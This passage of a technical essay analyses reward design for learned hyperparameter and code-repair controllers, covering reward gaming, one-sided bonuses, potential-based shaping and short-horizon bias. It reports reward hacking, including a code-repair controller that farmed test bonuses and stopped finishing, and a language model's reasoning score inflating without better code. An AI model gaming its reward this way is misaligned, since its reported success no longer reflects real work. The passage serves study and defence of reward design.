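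A natural reference point for judging a hyperparameter controller is the training run the engineer would otherwise have used, with a fixed value or a scripted schedule. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a similar one. It calls the result with no agent deployed the baseline value and treats anything below it as detrimental. The controller in the example was clearly beneficial if the engineer would have left $\tau$ at 0.3, but slightly harmful if the alternative was the standard softmax temperature of 1.0. Marklund and colleagues also caution that a result below the baseline is not necessarily a catastrophe, as when a robot knocks over a vase.

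#### The point where the objective turns

Neither definition identifies when a run starts to go wrong. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) identify this point for methods with a single parameter that controls how hard they optimize, such as the number of sampled answers. They define the hacking threshold as the parameter value beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising. For several sampling methods, they proved that as the parameter increases, the average true reward either moves in only one direction or reverses exactly once.

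The proof doesn't cover learned controllers, but the idea still applies if we treat distance travelled as the parameter. For a controller that starts at 0.3, the threshold is at 1.0. A controller that starts at 1.5 and moves down to 1.2 improves the model all the way, while one that starts at 1.0 harms it from the first step. The same reward can therefore lead to steady improvement, immediate harm, or improvement followed by harm, depending on the starting value.

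It seems best to judge the move from 1.0 to 1.2 separately from the whole run. That move is gaming, because the controller raises its reward while making the intended objective worse. The whole run, from 0.3 to 1.2, is still better than staying at 0.3. Stopping at 1.0 would be better than either, but the designer would need a measure of $J$ to know when to stop.

### Fitting noise in the validation set

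The bonus in the quadratic example is a flaw in the reward formula. A controller rewarded only on validation loss doesn't have that flaw, but it can still score well by fitting the quirks of one validation set. Gao and colleagues suggest treating overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample and the real objective includes performance on data outside that sample.

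Noise on its own has a milder effect than the bonus, though. Suppose that the validation score $S$ of a setting is its true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, with both normally distributed and the noise averaging zero. Gao and colleagues' result then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid S] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(S - \mathbb{E}[X]\big)\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

If true quality varies between settings with a standard deviation of 0.01 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, about one fifth of a setting's validation advantage carries over to new data. A setting that scores 0.05 above average on the validation set is then, on average, only 0.01 better on new data, but a higher score still predicts a better setting. Gao and colleagues conclude that this kind of noise can't explain why their gold score eventually fell. They attribute the fall mostly to optimization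 producing answers unlike those the proxy was trained to judge.

The formula describes an average, so an individual run can still end with a setting that does worse on new data than the default. This is called overtuning, and it counts as gaming in the sense used for the quadratic example, since the score goes up and the objective goes down. If the model improves by less than the score indicates, the score is inflated but the controller hasn't done any harm.

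Fresh data can help tell noise from a faulty bonus. When an engineer scores the chosen setting on a new validation set, gains that came from noise tend to disappear, but the bonus of $0.4\tau$ remains. Collecting more validation data would reduce the noise, but the reward would still peak at 1.2 because the bonus is part of its formula.

### A correct reward, poorly optimized

Without the bonus, $R = J$, but the controller can still lower $J$ if its steps are too large. At $\tau = 0.3$ the slope is 1.4, so a controller that moves by 1.1 times the slope raises $\tau$ to 1.84 and lowers $J$ from −0.49 to −0.71. The next step overshoots further in the other direction.

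This isn't gaming under either definition, because two identical reward functions can't rank policies in opposite orders, and a policy that maximizes $J$ can't do worse than the base policy on $J$. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking is somewhat ambiguous, because a policy "optimized for" the proxy could mean any policy produced by training, however badly the training went. Their formal condition for a hackable proxy is clearer, because it applies to a policy that actually maximizes the reward.

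In practice, an engineer can tell this failure from gaming by the reward, which rises in gaming but fell here along with the model's quality. If both fall, the engineer should check the controller's step size before rewriting the reward.

### Random drift

A controller can also drift to a worse setting without responding to its reward. Guardian's printed code would do this, because the reward has no effect on the average action. A correct implementation of REINFORCE could also drift for a long time if it had no baseline.

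To see how long, let $z$ be the random part of an action, measured in standard deviations. Suppose the reward is $-5.4 + 0.01z$. The first number is close to the validation losses that Atri reports, with the sign reversed, and the second is an assumption that moving up by one standard deviation is worth 0.01. Apart from a constant factor, REINFORCE multiplies the reward by $z$, which gives an update of

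$$-5.4\,z + 0.01\,z^2$$

The first term averages zero and has a standard deviation of 5.4, so it is pure noise. The second term averages 0.01, and this is the signal. Over $n$ samples, the signal adds up to $0.01n$ while the noise typically grows to $5.4\sqrt{n}$. They are equal when

$$n = \left(\frac{5.4}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 290{,}000$$

Atri's full training run has 8,030 steps. If Guardian acted at every step, the accumulated noise would still be about six times the signal. With one action per epoch, it would be about 50 times the signal. A baseline of exactly −5.4 would remove the first term, and the signal would match the remaining noise after two samples. Even a baseline off by 0.1 would reduce the requirement to about 100 samples. Real validation losses also fluctuate for reasons unrelated to the action, so the actual numbers would be higher in every case.

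Drift can do more harm than gaming. Suppose $\tau$ starts at 1.0 in the quadratic example and drifts by about 0.3, a typical distance for Guardian's printed code. $J$ then falls to −0.09 on average, compared with −0.04 at the gamed setting. The average reward falls too, from 0.40 to 0.31, so drift usually looks different from gaming.

A single run can be misleading, however. If $\tau$ drifts from 1.0 to 1.2 by chance, the reward rises and the quality falls by exactly as much as they would under gaming. Repeating the run with different random seeds should distinguish drift from gaming. A controller that responds to the bonus will tend to move $\tau$ towards 1.2 each time, whereas drift will leave it above 1.0 in some runs and below in others.

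### Whether gaming implies intent

One objection to the word "gaming" is that it implies a purpose, and a policy network as small as Guardian's seems unlikely to have one. The word could lead engineers to look for deception when they should be checking a formula. Some of the literature encourages this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), for example, applies one term to everything from wordy answers to rewritten tests, and describes reward hacking in large models as a "strategic consequence" of training against imperfect evaluators.

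The formal definitions, however, don't involve intent. They compare how policies score under two reward functions, so they apply equally to a person, a neural network or a fixed rule. Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" for any search process that tends to move towards higher proxy reward, such as gradient descent. One of their examples is a circuit designed by simulated evolution, which was supposed to contain an oscillator but instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers. In the quadratic example, the slope of $R$ is enough to move the controller past 1.0.

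The objection is a good reason to treat deliberate manipulation as a separate category. Gao and colleagues call it "adversarial Goodhart" when a policy actively manipulates the proxy. They thought their own models weren't capable of this, but the gold score still fell.

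## Bonus terms that pay without a better model

Guardian's reward adds a bonus when the validation loss falls but no matching penalty when it rises. The bonus makes small improvements stand out, but a controller can also get it by raising the loss and then lowering it again.

Randløv and Alstrøm had the same problem with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded an agent for riding towards a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their 1998 account in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* and gives a simple numerical example. Each step has a reward of −1, and a step towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it does both, and it can repeat this indefinitely.

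### Raising the loss and lowering it again

Let $L_k$ be the validation loss after the controller's $k$-th decision. Without its third term, Guardian's reward is

$$R_k = -L_k + \lambda\,(L_{k-1}-L_k)_+$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus and the plus sign again turns negative values into zero. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of each later reward.

Compare two controllers that start at the same loss. One keeps the loss where it is. The other takes an action that raises the loss by $a$, followed by an action that restores it. The second controller gets $a$ less than the first after the rise and $\lambda a$ more after the fall. With discounting, the difference between them is

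$$-a + \gamma\lambda a = a(\gamma\lambda - 1)$$

The detour therefore gives the controller a net gain exactly when $\gamma\lambda$ exceeds 1. With $\lambda = 2$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $a = 0.10$, the controller loses 0.10 and then gains 0.18, so it nets 0.08 even though the trainee is no better than before.

Repetition makes this worse. In a run of 110 decisions with $\lambda = 2$ and no discounting, the controller would earn 5.5 from 55 such detours, about as much as it would earn by keeping the validation loss 0.05 lower throughout the run.

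A slow trainee gives some protection. If the loss stays high for $m$ decisions before it comes back down, the detour lowers the undiscounted reward by $ma$ and still adds only one bonus of $\lambda a$, so it raises the total reward only if $\lambda$ exceeds $m$. Guardian's $\lambda$ is unpublished, so we don't know whether it exceeds this threshold.

The source of the profit is easier to see if we split the bonus in two:

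$$\lambda(L_{k-1}-L_k)_+ = \lambda(L_{k-1}-L_k) + \lambda(L_k-L_{k-1})_+$$

The first part rewards improvements and penalizes setbacks at the same rate. Without discounting, its total over a run is $\lambda(L_0 - L_N)$, which depends only on the first and last losses. The second part adds $\lambda$ for every unit by which the loss rises. A bonus for improvement with no penalty for setbacks is therefore a symmetric bonus plus a reward for setbacks.

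Unsteady training also produces this bonus, without any deliberate cycle. If the measured loss fluctuates around a constant level with independent normal noise of standard deviation $s$, the expected bonus is $\lambda s/\sqrt{\pi}$ per decision, or about 0.023 with $\lambda = 2$ and $s = 0.02$. A learning rate that makes the loss fluctuate more would increase the expected bonus.

All of this is arithmetic about what the reward pays. Whether a controller would find the cycle depends on how it learns.

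### Controllers that count only the next reward

Guardian's printed code counts only the immediate reward, which is the same as setting $\gamma$ to zero, so $\gamma\lambda$ can't exceed 1 for any $\lambda$. An action that raises the loss gets a lower reward, and the bonus for the later recovery goes to a different action, so Guardian couldn't learn to profit from the cycle even if its gradient error were corrected.

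The controller could learn to gamble, though. Each unit of improvement on the current loss adds $1+\lambda$ to the reward, while each unit of deterioration subtracts only 1. Suppose the loss is 5.40 and $\lambda = 1$. A safe action leaves the loss at 5.40, for a reward of −5.40. A risky action leads to 5.32 or 5.50 with equal probability. Its rewards are −5.24 and −5.50, which average −5.37. The risky action therefore gets 0.03 more reward on average, even though it makes the loss 0.01 worse on average.

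Guardian has limited room for this because its temperature moves by only about 0.03 at a time. A controller that can double the learning rate, as Hansen's could, has more room. If an engineer switched Guardian to PPO, configured it to learn from later rewards as well as the next one, and kept the same reward, Guardian could learn the cycle whenever $\gamma\lambda$ was above 1.

### Potential-based shaping

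Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses a designer can add without changing which policies are best. Their method starts with a potential $\Phi$, a function that assigns a number to each state. The bonus for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The theorem is that adding the bonus does not change which policies are optimal, under conditions that depend on whether and how a run ends.

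#### The proof

Take a run that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$ and add up the discounted bonuses:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\gamma^k\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\big) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential between the starting and final states appears once with a plus sign, when the run enters the state, and once with a minus sign, when the run leaves it. The two terms have the same power of $\gamma$, so they cancel. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ doesn't depend on what the controller does. As long as the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ disappears, the bonus changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking.

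*Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) states the result in this form, where the constant is the negative of the average starting potential. The result covers mediocre policies as well as optimal ones, so the original and shaped rewards are unhackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. The proof also works for a controller that sees only a few measurements of the trainee, because the cancellation happens along every run, whatever the policy observes.

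Klassen's slides give another proof from the Bellman equation, which defines an action's value as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides gives the Bellman equation for the shaped problem. Shaping therefore lowers all the optimal action values in a state by the same $\Phi(s)$, so the best action does not change.

#### How the run ends

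If a run never ends, the last term shrinks to zero provided that $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that shaping takes back the added potential in the next transition. A run that ends has no transition after its last state, so that state's potential has to be zero.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the agent starts from a state of zero potential, the shaped rewards are $1000\gamma$ and $100+10\gamma$, so the first state wrongly gets the higher shaped reward whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.10. Setting both final potentials to zero makes the second state the better choice again.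 Without discounting, Klassen's version of the theorem also requires every policy to reach an end state with certainty.

Grześ points out that the rule covers runs that stop after a fixed number of steps, whatever state they are in. Most training runs stop this way. A natural potential for a hyperparameter controller is $\Phi = -\lambda L$, which rises as the validation loss falls. If the designer forgets to set the last potential to zero, the leftover term $-\gamma^N\lambda L_N$ rewards a low final validation loss. This can change the ranking of policies, but probably in a direction the designer likes, and the controller can collect the extra reward only once.

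#### Why the one-sided bonus falls outside the theorem

Under a potential-based bonus, moving from $s$ to $s'$ and back earns a discounted total of

$$\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s)-\Phi(s')\big) = -(1-\gamma^2)\,\Phi(s)$$

This doesn't depend on $s'$, so a big detour earns the same as a small one or none. The one-sided bonus earns $\gamma\lambda a$, which grows with the size of the detour, and no choice of $\Phi$ can reproduce that.

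The following table shows how the detour changes the controller's reward under different bonuses, with $\lambda = 2$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $a = 0.10$ as before.

| Bonus | When the loss rises | When it falls back, discounted | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| One-sided, $\lambda(L_{k-1}-L_k)_+$ | −0.10 | +0.18 | +0.08 |
| Two-sided, $\lambda(L_{k-1}-L_k)$ | −0.30 | +0.18 | −0.12 |
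| Potential-based, $\lambda(L_{k-1}-\gamma L_k)$ | −0.28 | +0.18 | −0.10 |

The potential-based bonus doesn't change how much return the detour loses. The simple two-sided bonus is safe here too, because it equals the potential-based one plus $-\lambda(1-\gamma)L_k$, and adding that term only scales the original reward, $-L_k$, by 1.2. For a reward like Guardian's, removing the plus sign from the formula would be enough to stop the cycle from increasing the return.

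A controller penalized for setbacks might never explore, so some designers may prefer to reward only new record lows in the loss. The bonus could be $\lambda$ times the amount by which the loss beats its previous best. Raising the loss and then restoring it earns no bonus, and without discounting, the bonuses over a run can't exceed $\lambda$ times the drop from the starting loss to the best one. The bonus is also a difference of potentials if the state includes the best loss so far. A noisy measurement can still produce a false record, but that makes the next record harder to reach.

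#### What the theorem leaves open

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added bonus can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about how the environment behaves. Such a bonus doesn't always cause harm. With $\gamma\lambda$ below 1, for example, the simple detour lowers the return even under the one-sided bonus.

Designers sometimes want to change the potential during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko that allows this. The bonus must use the potential as it stood when the run left one state and as it stood when the run arrived at the next, so that each value added is later subtracted. A hyperparameter controller needs to follow this rule if the program measures validation loss on a different random sample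 each time. Storing each measurement and subtracting that same number at the next step keeps the cancellation exact.

Bahrpeyma also corrects a common overstatement, that a loop under potential-based shaping earns no bonus at all. Individual steps around the loop can pay well. A controller that counts only the next reward might take such a step for its own sake, so the guarantee belongs to controllers that count the whole return with the same $\gamma$ that appears in the bonus. (With the loss-based bonuses in the table, even a short-sighted controller would still prefer the lower loss.)

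The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping preserves the original reward's ranking of policies. Here the original reward is the negative of the validation loss, summed over the run. If a policy can lower this loss without improving the finished model on new data, that flaw will remain after shaping.

### A code-repair controller that stopped finishing

In a 2026 course project at Stanford University, two students trained a small controller that learned to collect bonuses in ways that hurt its performance on the task. It chose steps in a code-repair process rather than adjusting a hyperparameter, so the result is more relevant to reward design than to training settings. The policy was about as simple as Guardian's, with two hidden layers of 64 units and 6,729 parameters.

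The controller directed a language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, whose weights stayed fixed. Each attempt began with a faulty Python program and some tests. At every step the controller chose one of eight actions. Five called the language model, for instance to edit the program or write a new test. The other three inspected the program, ran the tests or ended the attempt. Attempts also ended after 20 steps. The controller's inputs were 30 numbers, including the count of failing tests and the last three actions, but none of the code.

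The students trained the controller with PPO under three rewards:

- The sparse reward was 1 for ending the attempt with all visible tests passing, and 0 otherwise.
- The cost-aware reward subtracted a charge at the end for the tokens and test runs used.
- The shaped reward added eight smaller terms to the sparse reward, to encourage careful checking.

Four of the eight terms were bonuses. The controller received 0.02 for running the tests after an edit, 0.05 for each test that stopped failing, 0.05 for adding a valid test and 0.10 if a new test exposed an existing bug. The other four were penalties of 0.02 or 0.05 for repeated actions, redundant tests, syntax errors and ending without testing.

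Each controller trained for about 4,000 steps, with five random seeds per reward. The table gives results on 29 held-out problems. The success rates are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores.

| Method | Problems solved | Language-model calls per problem | Average steps per attempt in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped reward | 0% | 9.04 | 14.5 |
| Sparse reward | 73.6% | 4.84 | 6.4 |
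| Cost-aware reward | 78.2% | 3.42 | 5.2 |
| Random actions | 48.3% | 3.17 | |
| One answer, no controller | 79.3% | 1.00 | |

The shaped controller's success rate peaked near 0.83 at update 9 of 62, on a sample of ten problems that the students used to track progress. Four of the five seeds reached 0.8 to 0.9, while the fifth never solved a problem. Three of the four successful seeds had dropped to zero by update 19 and the other by update 29, and none recovered.

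By the end of training, 31% of the controller's actions were running tests, compared with 8% for the cost-aware controller, and 4% were ending the attempt, compared with 19%. The students' explanation is that the controller was repeatedly collecting bonuses and avoiding the one action that would stop them.

#### The patch that failed

The first version of the shaped reward gave the testing bonus every time the controller ran the tests after an edit, so the controller could increase its reward by running them repeatedly. The students changed it to give the bonus only for the first run after each edit, but all five seeds still ended at zero.

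The likely reason is that the patch closed one of the smaller loopholes. Test runs made up 31% of the 14.5 steps in a typical attempt, so the four or five runs were worth less than 0.10 in total. A new test that exposed a bug could earn 0.15 from two bonuses, and seven such tests would be worth more than a successful repair.

The bonus of 0.05 for each test that stops failing looks like another loophole, and it resembles Guardian's improvement bonus. No listed term penalizes an edit that makes tests fail, so the controller could increase its reward by breaking a program and then repairing it. The students didn't remove the terms one at a time, so we can't tell which ones the controller exploited.

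#### How strong the evidence is

The change in behaviour is good evidence that the bonuses drew the controller away from its task, since the sparse and cost-aware controllers didn't collapse. It is weaker evidence that the controller found the best way to earn its reward. A controller that collected bonuses for 19 steps and then ended the attempt with a working program would earn both the bonuses and the 1 for success. The students report success rates and action frequencies but not the shaped reward over time, which would show whether it kept rising as success fell.

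The zeros may also exaggerate how much the policy had changed. Its choices were still fairly random, with an entropy of 1.84 compared with 2.08 for eight equally likely actions, and completely random actions solved almost half the problems. But the students describe the evaluation runs as deterministic, which probably means the controller always took its most likely action. If that action was never to end the attempt, the controller would never finish, even though it finished fairly often in training, when it sampled its actions.

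The students tested one set of bonuses in one environment and don't claim that every detailed reward is exploitable. They also note that training was short, that they used five seeds when the usual advice is ten or more, and that they didn't test larger or smaller controllers. They didn't use the 29 held-out problems for updates, but they could see the scores on those problems during training, and they left a further reserved set unused.

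### Paying bonuses only after success

The students cite a remedy that they did not try, which is to pay the bonuses only when the attempt succeeds. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, a paper first titled *Posterior-GRPO*, applied it to a language model that learns to write code. The model writes out its reasoning before each program, and a separate reward model scores the reasoning between 0 and 1. The full reward is

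$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{tests}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{tests}}=1]\;R_{\text{reasoning}}$$

The format term is 1 for an answer with the right layout, and the tests term is 1 if the program passes every test. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ makes the reasoning score count only for programs that pass.

To test the gate, Fan and colleagues also ran a version without it, which added the reasoning score to every answer. The score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps while coding performance stagnated. With the gate, the score rose slowly and stayed moderate as performance improved. They also tried a softer gate, which multiplied the reasoning score by the share of tests passed. Over the first 500 steps, the strict gate performed best, followed by the softer gate and then the version with no gate.

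The gated reward also did better than a reward with no reasoning score. After full training with the gated reward, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 58.5% across coding benchmarks, compared with 54.9% when the reward included only format and tests, and 50.4% before training. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the averages were 51.5% with the gated reward and 48.0% without the reasoning score.

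A gate makes it harder to trade success for bonuses but doesn't prevent it. Suppose every answer has the right format, a share $p$ of the programs pass, and the reasoning scores average $q$ whether or not the program passes. The average reward is $1+p+q$ without the gate and $1+p+pq$ with it.

| Policy | Programs that pass, $p$ | Reasoning score, $q$ | Reward without gate | Reward with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
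| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.90 | 1.78 |
| B | 0.30 | 1.00 | 2.30 | 1.60 |
| C | 0.40 | 1.00 | 2.40 | 1.80 |

Without the gate, policy B earns a higher reward than A despite solving half as many problems. The gate corrects this, but C still scores slightly higher than A. If raising the reasoning score meant producing fewer working programs, a gated reward could still favour the wrong policy. With a smaller weight, the reasoning score could make up for only a smaller shortfall in working programs.

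Hyperparameter controllers have no obvious equivalent of passing the tests. A designer could withhold all bonuses until the end of a run and grant them only if the final validation loss beat that of an ordinary schedule. This gate would deny the bonus to a controller that damaged the model. But a controller that beat the schedule comfortably could still increase its bonus by running a few cycles along the way, because it can earn the improvement bonus many times, whereas each program in ReCode gets one reasoning score of at most 1. The designer would also need to cap the total bonus or base it on a potential. The gate would be only as reliable as the validation loss, while a unit test checks directly whether a program does what the test requires.

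### Rewards that discourage exploration

A reward can also fail without any bonus for the controller to exploit. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) studies a controller that adjusts a setting while another algorithm runs. This task is closer to hyperparameter control than code repair is, although the algorithm being adjusted doesn't train a model.

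The controller tuned a genetic algorithm, which improves a candidate solution by generating variations of it and keeping good ones. The algorithm's task, OneMax, was to find a hidden string of $n$ bits when the only feedback is how many bits are correct. The controller observed the current score and chose how many variations to generate (the population size) from the powers of two. It learned with a double deep Q-network (DDQN), a refinement of the method Hansen used. The goal was to find the string with as few evaluations of candidates as possible.

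The reward at each step was the improvement in the score minus the number of evaluations used. Every run that finds the string ends with a score of $n$, so runs with the same starting score have the same total improvement. Without discounting, their total rewards differ only by the number of evaluations used, so a controller can't raise its total by wasting evaluations.

Even so, the controller did badly. It often found good policies early in training, then lost them and ended up choosing a population size of 1 almost everywhere. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to under-exploration. A larger population uses more evaluations immediately, while its benefits come later, so the controller settled on the smallest size before it had learned how well larger ones worked. Making it choose at random more often, up to half the time, didn't solve the problem.

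Subtracting a constant from every reward worked much better. The table shows the average number of evaluations needed under the best policy from each training run, averaged over ten runs.

| Reward or rule | $n=100$ | $n=200$ | $n=300$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 644 | 1,409 | 2,500 |
| Original reward divided by $n$ | 584 | 1,364 | 2,078 |
| Original reward plus 3 | 681 | 1,579 | 2,584 |
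| Original reward minus 3 | 542 | 1,195 | 1,944 |
| Original reward minus an adaptive constant | 542 | 1,179 | 1,830 |
| Rule derived from theory | 593 | 1,249 | 1,889 |
| Near-optimal policy | 531 | 1,122 | 1,725 |

The adaptive constant is one fifth the magnitude of the median reward measured over an initial period of random actions. With it, the controller beat the theoretical rule at all three sizes.

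This differs from gaming because the controller's mistakes lower its reward as well as its performance. Discounting complicates this slightly, since the controller used $\gamma = 0.99$ and some of a slow policy's penalties come far in the future, where they count for less. In a December extension of the study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) found that removing the discount helped DDQN.

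#### Why subtracting a constant helps

Potential-based shaping explains the effect of the constant. With $\gamma = 0.99$, giving every state a potential of 300 produces a bonus of $0.99 \times 300 - 300 = -3$ at each step, the same as subtracting 3 from every reward. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that a learner with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as a learner that has no bonuses but starts with value estimates raised by the potential. Subtracting 3 therefore acts like starting with estimates that are 300 too high. When the controller tries an action, the estimate for that action drops towards its true value, so the untried actions look better and the controller tries them next. Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence is exact for tables of values but may not be for neural networks.

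The constant can still change which policy is best, however, because a OneMax run ends, and the final state would need a potential of zero to keep the ranking of policies unchanged. Subtracting 3 at every step penalizes each round of the genetic algorithm. Suppose one policy needs 500 evaluations in 100 rounds and another needs 540 in 60. The first is better because it uses fewer evaluations, but the penalty adds 300 to its total and only 180 to the other's, so the second ends up with the lower total, 720 against 800. Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that exploring more was worth this risk, since a constant of 5 brought the controller within about 1% of the near-optimal policy at $n = 200$.

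A hyperparameter controller that makes a fixed number of decisions per run avoids this side effect, because the total penalty is the same for every policy. But if it uses a policy gradient, it may not get the benefit either, because a baseline that tracks the average reward cancels out any constant and leaves the updates unchanged. The December extension also tested PPO on OneMax, where PPO failed to find effective policies even after an automated search over its own settings.

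## Rewarding the next validation score instead of the final model

A controller can learn to produce a worse model even when its reward has no bonus terms and its validation data is clean and unlimited. The designer cares about the loss at the end of training, but the controller gets a reward after every decision. How those rewards add up determines how much the final loss counts toward the controller's objective.

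### Discounted drops in loss

The learning-rate controller from 2017 is a simple case. At each step, Xu and colleagues reward it with the drop in loss, $f_t - f_{t+1}$. They use the training loss, but the algebra is the same for validation loss. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the total reward over a long run is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t (f_t - f_{t+1}) = f_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1} f_t$$

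Each loss $f_t$ after $f_0$ appears twice on the left, with weight $\gamma^t$ where a step starts from it and $-\gamma^{t-1}$ where a step ends at it, for a total of $-(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}$. The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}$ sum to one, so the return is the starting loss minus a weighted average of all later losses, with the earliest weighted most heavily. When $\gamma = 0.9$, the losses from the first ten steps carry 65% of the weight, however long the run lasts.

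Compare two invented runs that both start at a loss of 1.0, with $\gamma = 0.9$:

| Run | Final loss | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|
| A: drops to 0.5 at once and stays there | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| B: sits at 0.9 for ten steps, then drops to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.34 |

Run B ends with the better model but gets the lower return. Its return would be higher only if $\gamma$ were above about 0.946. If Run B stayed at 0.9 for 100 steps, $\gamma$ would have to be above about 0.994.

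The same weights describe a run that has a 10% chance of stopping after every step. The discounted return is therefore exactly right for a designer who expects the run to be interrupted at random, after ten steps on average, but wrong for one who knows it will finish.

Without discounting, a run of $T$ steps earns $f_0 - f_T$, so only the final loss matters. Xu and colleagues allow $\gamma = 1$ but don't report the value they used. They do write that a slow start is worth it if the final loss is much lower. On MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, their controller started slowly and finished with the lowest loss of the methods they compared.

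A designer who needs a discount could use $f_t - \gamma f_{t+1}$ as the whole reward. This is the potential-based bonus without the final potential set to zero. In a run of fixed length, the discounted rewards add up to $f_0 - \gamma^T f_T$, which ranks policies by final loss alone. But when runs are long, the final loss has very little influence on learning, because $\gamma^T$ is about 0.00004 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 steps.

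The 2017 reward also favours short-term gains in a second way. It measures the loss before and after each step on the same mini-batch, the small sample of training data used for that step. A large step can fit that sample at the expense of the rest of the data. Xu and colleagues partly counter this by updating the controller's actor network on a different sample, which pushes it towards smaller learning rates when the two samples would lead to different updates.

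### Adding up the validation loss

The 2019 controller receives the negative validation loss as its reward after each of about 100 decisions. Without discounting, its return is the negative sum of those losses, so the final loss has the same weight as any other, about 1%. This return would suit a run that was equally likely to stop after any decision.

The undiscounted sum gives later rewards more weight than a discount of 0.9 does. If runs A and B each lasted 100 decisions, B would have the higher sum as long as it stayed at 0.9 for no more than 42 of them. With the discount, the limit is five decisions.

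Xu and colleagues chose per-step rewards because they make it easier to work out which decisions led to a good or bad result, a problem called credit assignment. A single final reward gives the algorithm only one number for 100 decisions. The researchers don't report how much better the per-step version worked.

The schedules their controller learned are fairly reassuring. In two of the four cases it raised the learning rate and then lowered it, and in a third it did the same after an initial flat stretch. A controller that optimized only the next measurement would probably have cut the rate early. Controllers trained on CIFAR-10 also transferred to Fashion-MNIST without further training, where they gave a residual network a test loss of 0.2315, compared with 0.2443 for the best CIFAR-10 schedule. But every run lasted 1,000 steps, so these results don't show how the controllers would do in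 longer runs.

### Short-horizon bias

Tuning can require thousands of repeated runs, so researchers often score each setting after far fewer steps than the real run will take. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) found that this strongly biases the tuning method towards small learning rates.

The bias comes from the shape of the loss, which is steep along some directions in weight space and nearly flat along others. With a high learning rate, gradient noise keeps the weights bouncing across the steep directions while they make steady progress along the flat ones. Lowering the rate reduces the bouncing, so the loss falls at once, but progress along the flat directions almost stops.

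#### The noisy quadratic

Wu and colleagues analysed this with a simple model of the loss:

$$\hat{L}(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i(\theta_i - c_i)^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the curvature in direction $i$. The minimum $c_i$ moves randomly around its true position at every step, with variance $\sigma_i^2$, which imitates the noise of training on small batches.

An invented example with two directions shows the trade-off. Let the curvatures be 1 and 0.01 and, as in their experiments, let $\sigma_i^2 = 1/h_i$. The steep direction starts with an expected loss of 0.5 and the flat one with 2.0, leaving out the constant part that no schedule can remove. Ordinary gradient descent then gives these expected losses:

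| Learning rate | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 2.04 | 1.66 |
| 1.0 throughout | 2.14 | 0.77 |
| 1.0 for 90 steps, then 0.1 | 2.14 | 0.41 |

The low rate is ahead after ten steps and far behind after 100. A controller that chose between the two rates every ten steps, judging each by the loss ten steps later, would choose 0.1 every time and finish with a loss of 1.66.

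Wu and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,000 directions for 250 steps. Their greedy schedule chose the learning rate and momentum (the share of the previous update that carries over into the next) that minimized the expected loss one step ahead. They compared it with a schedule optimized for the loss at step 250 and with the best constant settings they could find. The greedy schedule ended with a loss of 63.86, compared with 42.19 for the constant settings and 4.25 for the schedule optimized for step 250.

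The greedy schedule used the exact expected loss, so measurement error can't explain why it failed. It cut the learning rate very early, while the optimized schedule kept the rate high for about 50 steps, during which the loss in the steepest directions hardly fell.

Optimizing only the final loss had a drawback too. Without a cap on the learning rate, the optimized schedule let the loss grow very large in the middle of the run before bringing it back down. Wu and colleagues considered this unstable for realistic problems, so they capped the learning rate.

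#### The two conditions

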